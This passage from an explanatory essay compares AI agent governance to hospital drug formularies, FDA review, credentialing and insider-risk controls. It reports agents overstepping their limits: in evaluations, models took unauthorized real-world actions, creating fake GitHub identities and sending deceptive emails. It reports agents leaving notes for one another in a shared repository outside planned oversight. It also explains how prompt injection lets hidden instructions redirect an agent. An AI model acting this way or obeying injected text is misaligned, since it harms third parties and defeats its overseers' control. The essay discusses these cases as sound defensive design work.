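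In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency asks whether a device should get extra oversight for acting in several steps, using outside tools and giving people fewer chances to review. The discussion paper also raises the idea of letting a model's developer file confidential information with the FDA once, for every company building a device on that model to refer to. Device makers would not have to request the same facts separately, and banks could use a similar arrangement.

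None of this is policy yet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is not even draft guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to take these approaches. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 public comments with widely differing advice.

### Proposals for an approval agency

Some writers want a public body to do this work. Palmieri and colleagues argue that a rational system would do much of it once, with authority, rather than separately in thousands of hospitals. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for federal oversight of the most capable models, partly because the government has classified intelligence and weapons-defense expertise that no company can match. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint came out in June alongside a bipartisan draft bill,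 the Great American AI Act. Lori Trahan, one of the two representatives behind that draft, also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership. For medicine, RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centers develop and use. On the other side, Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street told Nolan that the White House's private arrangements already amount to a "de facto licensing regime". Even if Congress created an agency that approved models, a bank would still have to decide what its own agent may do, just as hospitals still choose among approved drugs.

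### What a local committee can do without a regulator

Early formulary committees had little protection against a bad remedy beyond their own experience, so the fact that they operated without a regulator doesn't show that their formularies were safe.

A better reply is that an organization can limit what an agent reaches, whereas a hospital can't do the same with a drug. Once a patient swallows a pill, the hospital can't keep it out of the liver, so someone must establish beforehand that the liver will tolerate it. An organization can keep an agent out of the payment system, so it doesn't need to know everything about a model before using it in tiers 1 and 2, where the agent can only read and draft.

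This reply gets weaker as the permissions grow. An agent that pays suppliers needs access to the payment system, and the organization then has to rely on its own tests, which are much smaller than the trials behind a drug. The committee should be slower to admit tier 4 agents than if a competent regulator had tested them.

Some writers think local review would be better than central review. *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* argues that national regulators can't keep up with the volume. It estimated in 2022 that the FDA would need almost three times its resources by 2030 even if the number of AI devices grew at a steady rate. A central reviewer also can't see the local conditions that determine whether a tool works. But the proposal keeps central review for AI that could seriously harm patients and works without a clinician's check, and for AI meant for nationwide use.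 By those criteria, an agent that changes prescriptions on its own should go to a national regulator, and an agent that thousands of hospitals start using in the same month might need to as well.

### Instructions from strangers

A drug has the same effect whatever anyone writes on the bottle, but an agent's behavior depends on the text it reads. It receives its owner's instructions and the documents it is working on in much the same form, so if a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*. The person who wrote the sentence doesn't need an account with the organization, only a way to get the text to the agent, such as an email or a web page.

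A language model can't separate commands from data as strictly as ordinary software can, because it has to interpret everything it reads to do its job. An agent that summarizes contracts must understand sentences such as "the buyer shall send payment by Friday" without sending any payment. Developers train models to ignore instructions from the wrong source, and filters catch many of these instructions, but neither works every time.

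A stranger can change how an admitted agent behaves without changing the agent, a problem that drug committees' work does not quite prepare them for. The listed configuration and test results are still correct, yet the agent does something it never did in testing.

A defender can assume that somebody will eventually fool the agent, and ask what it could then do. In the invoice example, the manufacturer might pay the right supplier twice, but not the wrong one, because the agent could not edit bank details. The same approach works for the bank's client email agent, even though that agent needs to read outsiders' messages, look up confidential accounts and send replies. The bank can set its mail system so that replies go only to the client's address on file and attachments come only from that client's folder. A stranger who hides an instruction in an email could still make the agent draft something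 foolish, but could not obtain another client's statement.

These limits reduce the damage but don't remove the risk. The agent might still send false information about a fee to the correct client address, so an employee has to catch such errors.

Agents can also exceed their task without outside interference. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails, according to Nolan. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

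These figures show that a list of permitted tasks won't limit an agent that has access to more than those tasks require. They don't show how often an office agent would misbehave, because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model, while its authority is set by the deployment. This supports judging agents by their permissions, which a committee can do without understanding the model.

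### When agents work together

Some drugs that are safe alone are dangerous in combination. Certain antibiotics, for instance, strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. To prevent this, hospitals give pharmacists a record of everything the patient takes and program the ordering system to warn about known interactions.

Agents can interact badly too. Suppose two departments each have an agent that reschedules meetings, one instructed to keep mornings free and the other to keep afternoons free. If both manage the same meeting and each responds within five seconds, they could move it 720 times in an hour, even though each agent passed its tests and is doing what the committee approved.

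An organization with 50 agents has 1,225 possible pairs, too many to test, but most agents never exchange anything. The committee can treat every connection as a permission that the entry must list, and review connected agents as one configuration. If an agent that reads outsiders' emails passes work to an agent that pays invoices, the pair belongs in tier 4 and needs testing against hidden instructions, even if the payment agent never reads the emails itself.

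Connections between agents can be hard to find because agents don't need a direct link to communicate. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers described agents that began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository while struggling with assigned security tasks. Nolan reports that this grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial solutions and handed over work. A reviewer who looked only at the planned connections could easily have missed the shared repository. Any folder that two agents can write to should therefore count as a connection.

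The comparison with drugs also weakens because a drug's chemistry does not change. Once researchers know that an antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, the warning remains valid for decades. Two agents may work well together only until a supplier updates one of them, so a retest after an update should include the agents that exchange work with the updated agent.

Interactions with other organizations' agents are the hardest to manage. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. The examples below apply these settings to the bank.

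| Who governs the agents | Example | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| One organization | The deal-summary agent passes figures to a reporting agent | Change or stop either agent |
| Several organizations, under agreed rules | The bank's purchasing agent deals with suppliers' agents on a shared platform | Control its own agent and ask the platform to enforce the rules |
| No central authority | Unknown agents contact the bank's agent over the internet | Limit what its own agent may accept, spend or disclose |

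Reid and colleagues warn that in the last two settings, failures can emerge that no single organization's controls can address. For example, if the suppliers' agents all settle on a high price, the bank may not be able to tell, and its committee has no authority over those agents.

A hospital has a milder form of this problem when patients take remedies they bought elsewhere. It can't control those remedies, so it asks about them and adjusts its own prescriptions. The bank can likewise require a person's signature on purchases above a certain price and compare offers with prices from outside the platform. These checks protect the bank reasonably well but do nothing for the other customers, whom only the platform or a public authority can protect.

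### Agents that last for one task

Suppose a company has 300 employees who each start four agents a day, for jobs such as comparing two contracts, and each agent disappears when it finishes. That comes to about 25,000 agents a month. A committee that meets monthly would not learn about most of them until they were gone.

Oswal and Cadeddu see this as a basic mismatch. Existing controls require someone to register a user or a program before it does anything. If an agent exists for only one task, registration will either delay the work or lead people to run their agents outside the system. They conclude that the organization should check an agent's authority when it acts.

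In their design, an agent must ask a separate program for permission before each action. The program identifies the agent by a credential that expires within minutes, then checks the proposed action, including details such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, against the organization's rules. Ordinary network controls can let an agent reach the payment system, but they can't restrict which payments it makes.

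The program blocks any action that no rule permits and logs the attempt, so an operator can decide whether to add a rule. It also checks an off switch before every action, so staff can stop an agent without waiting for its credential to expire. A check like this could have prevented the database deletion at PocketOS.

Under this design, every action has to wait for the checking program to respond. If the program fails, agents that depend on it stop working. Even if the program is available 99.9 percent of the time, they would be idle for about 43 minutes a month. An organization could accept this for payments and let agents that only read public documents continue during an outage.

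There is also little evidence of how well it works. Oswal and Cadeddu are from Aurite AI, which built the system. They say four of its five parts are running in private pilots, but they report no measured outcomes.

A defender of the comparison would reply that someone still has to write the rules. A program can block payments above $500, but people have to choose that limit, and in Oswal and Cadeddu's system the customer defines the actions and the policies. Hospitals have long used both rules and checks. The committee decides in advance which drugs doctors may use and under what conditions, and then the ordering system and a pharmacist check each order. An organization that copied only the committee would leave out those checks.

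For short-lived agents, the committee should therefore approve templates. One template might allow any employee to start an agent that reads up to 20 documents the employee can already open, writes one draft, has no access to email and expires after an hour. Staff could create thousands of agents from it without another committee decision. Hospitals do something similar with standing orders, which let a nurse give a flu vaccine to any patient who meets set criteria. An agent that needs more than the template allows would need its own request.

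A rule can check whether an action is allowed, but it often can't check whether the action is sensible. For example, a misleading reply to a client can have the correct recipient, the correct attachment and an acceptable length. Small permitted actions can also add up, so the rules need limits on totals, such as the invoice agent's limit of $25,000 a day.

The other weakness is that the program governs only the agents that ask it for permission. An employee who gives an agent a personal password bypasses it. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest checking several sources for discrepancies, such as the company's code, the software it is running and the credentials it has issued. A credential in use that appears nowhere in the company's code should be investigated immediately. They have built a separate tool for this search but have not yet connected it to the running system.

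### Organizations with few reviewers

A clinic with 40 staff doesn't have a data scientist, a security team and a lawyer to put on a committee, but it may face legal pressure to check AI as if it did. Palmieri and colleagues explain that courts judge hospitals by a standard of reasonable care, which guidance from respected bodies such as the Joint Commission helps to define. A doctor facing a lawsuit could cite that guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the AI. Courts may make allowances for limited resources, but a clinic can't count on them doing so.

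A shared committee saves the most work. Suppose a full review of an agent takes 60 hours, and 40 of those hours go to questions that are the same for every buyer, such as the supplier's security and the model's general weaknesses. Thirty clinics that each did the full review would spend 1,800 hours. If one committee handled the common questions and each clinic did the rest, the total would be 640 hours.

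The remaining 20 hours matter because each clinic has its own permissions, data and staff, and one product's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as the Epic sepsis model's did. A clinic that skips this work is relying on an approval of somebody else's configuration. Sharing a committee also means that if it misses a fault, 30 clinics have that fault at once. The committee should at least keep a list of which members use each agent, so that it can warn them all the same day.

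Certification helps less with deciding which AI agents to admit. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that the Joint Commission would offer its AI certificate to more than 22,000 health care organizations. A clinic could discover what it has neglected while preparing for the certificate, but the certificate doesn't cover individual products.

A certificate for the product would be more useful. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test algorithms for hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues write that the Biden administration was aligned with this approach but the Trump administration opposes it. Laboratories could test a supplier's standard agent well, but their results would be less informative once a clinic had connected the agent to its own records.

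A **purchasing group** of 200 small companies might obtain the terms on notice and updates that a supplier would refuse to any one of them. The group should not take a commission on sales, since it would then earn more by recommending more agents.

Most small organizations would probably do best with a shared committee for the common questions, a purchasing group for the contract, and one named employee who checks permissions locally. Until a clinic has all three, it can keep to tiers 1 and 2. It would miss some useful agents, but a clinic with 40 staff is unlikely to have enough invoices to need an agent that pays them without review.

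### Supervising an agent like a clinician

Hospitals use formularies for drugs, but for doctors they check licenses and training, grant permission for particular procedures, and supervise new staff until they have shown they can work alone. In 2025 Bressman and colleagues proposed a similar path of credentialing and supervised practice for clinical AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" to generative AI devices, inspired in part by how hospitals and licensing bodies evaluate clinicians.

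*A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI* gives a reason to prefer this model. The paper treats clinical AI as encoded medical knowledge and observes that nobody regulates the practice of medicine as if it were a drug. The same reasoning applies to an agent with a broad job. A formulary entry works well for an agent that matches invoices, because reviewers can define the task and count the errors, but less well for one that handles whatever a client writes in about. A manager can supervise the broader agent like a trainee, reading everything at first and then only the difficult cases.

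However, credentialing relies on assumptions about people. If a surgeon passes demanding exams, a hospital can reasonably expect them to also read a chart correctly. Reid and colleagues describe agents' abilities as "jagged", very strong in some areas and weak in others, so success at a hard task is poor evidence of success at an easier one. Hashimoto and colleagues add that AI errors can be less regular and predictable than human ones, and that models may make them with high confidence.

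A doctor's record also describes one person, who remembers past mistakes and could lose a license over another. When a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the agent's existing record describes the old model. A thousand copies of an agent can make the same mistake in one afternoon, whereas a trainee sees one patient at a time.

### Treating an agent as an insider risk

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argued in October 2026 that companies should manage AI models as insider risks. Companies already do this with employees. A payroll clerk may be honest and competent, but the company still limits which records the clerk can open, requires a second person to approve large transfers, and looks into unusual downloads. These controls also work if a thief has stolen the clerk's password.

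This model suits prompt injection better than a formulary does, because it is based on the assumption that a trusted party may come under someone else's control. Its checks also continue after admission, when the formulary committee has moved on to other requests. Many of the conditions for agents in tiers 3 and 4, such as separate accounts, spending limits and logs, are effectively insider controls.

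Some of the methods need changing for agents. The threat of dismissal deters an employee but not an agent. Alerts designed for people may flag an agent constantly, since it might open 500 files in a minute as part of its normal work. If the agent uses an employee's account, investigators can't tell from the logs which of the two acted, a problem that Oswal and Cadeddu also raise.

Insider-risk management also does little to assess whether an agent does its job well. An agent that writes poor summaries would raise no alarm if it never opened a forbidden file or sent anything out. The model also doesn't involve checking whether a standard report could do the same job for less.

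### Reviewing the supplier

Many companies already review a supplier before buying from it, asking how it protects data, which subcontractors it uses, whether it is financially sound and how quickly it will report a breach. For an agent, this review covers risks that a test of its work would never reveal, such as the possibility that its seller is about to go out of business.

Supplier review also covers a product's components. An agent combines a model, software, tools and many smaller components from other companies. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a system can identify an agent, authorize its actions and record them perfectly even though one of the agent's components was compromised the day before. A supplier that keeps an inventory of components can quickly tell its customers whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

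Vetting suppliers is a weak check because one supplier can sell both a harmless agent and a dangerous one. A bank might approve the company that makes its office software and then find that staff have used that software to build an agent with access to every client file. The supplier has done nothing wrong, so sending it a second questionnaire would not help. If an employee built the agent from free components, there may be no supplier to question.

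### Dividing the work

Using all of these models doesn't require four new committees, since most large organizations already have security and purchasing departments. The table shows which model best handles some of the problems the bank could have with its client email agent.

| Problem | Best handled by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another approved agent already does the job | Formulary | The committee compares products that do the same work |
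| The agent answers unusual questions badly | Credentialing | A supervisor reads its work before giving it more freedom |
| A stranger hides instructions in an email | Insider-risk management | Limits and alerts apply even when the agent has been misled |
| The vendor's subcontractor leaks client data | Supplier review | The contract and security checks cover the subcontractor |
| An employee starts an unlisted copy for one afternoon | Checks at the moment of action | The copy has no authority unless a rule gives it some |

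The formulary entry can keep the results in one place. The purchasing department fills in the supplier section, the security team sets and monitors the access limits, and the agent's owner keeps the record of supervised work. The coordinator needs to make sure that each section names the person responsible for it.

The models sometimes support conflicting decisions. Suppose the email agent has sent 10,000 good replies under supervision. A manager who thinks of the agent as a trainee would now let it work alone. A security officer would object that the replies are no evidence of how the agent would act if a stranger got a hidden instruction past the filters. As with the tiers, the good record can justify fewer checks on routine replies, but not permission to open more accounts or send statements to new addresses.
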